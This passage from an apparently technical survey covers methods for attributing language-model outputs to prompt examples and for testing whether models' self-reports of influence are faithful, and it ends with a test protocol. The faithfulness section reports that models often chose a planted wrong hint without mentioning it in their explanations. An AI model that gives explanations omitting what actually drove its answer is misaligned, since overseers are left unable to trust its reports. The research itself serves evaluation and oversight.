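Other methods trace influence back through the reasoning. Suppose a method assigns 80% of the answer's score to a reasoning sentence that states the rule and 2% directly to the decisive example, and assigns 70% of that sentence's score to the example. The example's total score is then $0.02 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.58$. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph of such links. Its method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. The tests removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured the change in the output's probability. Multiplying shares along a path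 has the same weakness as attention rollout, because a large share doesn't guarantee a large effect.

*Tokengeist* (2026) traces sources through conversations with AI agents in the same way. On one benchmark, this raised the average proportion of correct sources found by two attention-based scores from 18% to 87%. A text-similarity score that didn't use the model's internals also rose, from 39.8% to 76.5%, so much of the gain came from following the conversation back step by step. The benchmark also counts relevant sources as correct whether or not the model relied on them.

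Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Anchors* that some sentences in a model's reasoning influence what follows much more than others, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much each part of the reasoning influences later parts, using a number of runs proportional to the number of parts. In a decisive-example prompt, the natural sentence to examine is the one where the model first commits to a rule. The analyst can measure how removing the example changes the probability of that sentence.

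*DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed, replaces chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence token, and divides the resulting change in the response's score among those tokens. A token's share can be negative, and the shares add up exactly to the measured change. But the same total could be divided in many ways, so a correct total doesn't show that each example has the right share.

### Asking the model which example it used

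In the self-answer test, Ye and colleagues numbered the examples, told the model the correct answer, and asked for the single most helpful example. A model that is good at puzzles could pick the right one by comparing the examples, even if it had answered the original query from its default rule. Larger models may therefore have done better because they are better at solving puzzles, not because they report more accurately what they had used.

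Newer studies compare a model's report with what happens when its input changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions a change to the input if and only if that change altered the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. By that standard, a report that example seven was decisive should help someone predict the model's answer after example seven is relabelled.

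*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to report whether a suggested answer had influenced them. It examined cases where the model gave the suggested answer, including some where it would have given that answer anyway. A classifier given only the question and the suggestion ranked a random influenced answer above a random uninfluenced one 78% of the time. Adding the model's report raised this to 87%. When the classifier's input also included whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91% without the report and only 3 points more with it.

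The reports therefore contained some information about influence, but much of it was available from the question and the suggestion. The paper claims that the reports are accurate, not that they come from introspection. Training also helped less with kinds of information it hadn't included.

Removing part of a prompt can also give a misleading result when the model's default guess matches its original answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model to name the part of a prompt that most affects its answer, then checks by removing each part. One prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and the answer was 1. Without the puzzle's size and the people's speeds, the model still answered 1 in four of five runs, because it guessed a small number of hours. Removing the request to convert to hours changed all five answers. A model that reported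 relying on the speeds would be wrong by this measure, although nobody could work out the answer without them.

This kind of test also works on closed models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical examples whose correct answer was always option B. When B was wrong for the new question, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, which was accurate because the pattern had almost no effect on their answers.

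An explicit hint had a much larger effect. When the prompt gave a wrong answer as a hint, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A model's failure to mention part of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the part didn't influence its answer.

These 2026 studies mostly tested hints, suggestions and instructions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can name the prompt example it relied on. A prompt with one decisive example would be a good test, provided the question leaves out the correct answer and the analyst compares the model's report with the effects of both removing and relabelling examples.

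### Running the test on one's own model

1. Choose two rules and write examples that fit both. Use invented labels or unfamiliar content if the real labels would let the model answer from its training.
2. Make two versions of each prompt that differ only in the decisive example's label. Put that example in every position except the first equally often.
3. Run both versions and keep the pairs the model answers correctly. Report how many pairs this excludes.
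4. Remove the decisive example and record the probabilities of both answers, which show the model's default on that prompt.
5. Measure the removal effect of every example, and the relabelling effect of the decisive one. If the model writes out its reasoning, let it write new reasoning after each change.
6. Compute the score under test without using these results. State the output it explains, the baseline if it has one, and how it combines tokens.
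7. Compare the score with picking at random, always picking the last example, and picking the text most similar to the query. Add prompts with an unusual example that fits both rules, to check whether the score merely finds whatever stands out.
8. Report the results separately for prompts where the default was right and where it was wrong, and by position and number of examples. With 100 independent prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and with 360 it is 2.6.
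9. Repeat the test at the prompt length and on the exact model that the score will be used for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a condition worth checking, which is that the model's training covered inputs altered in the way the test alters them.
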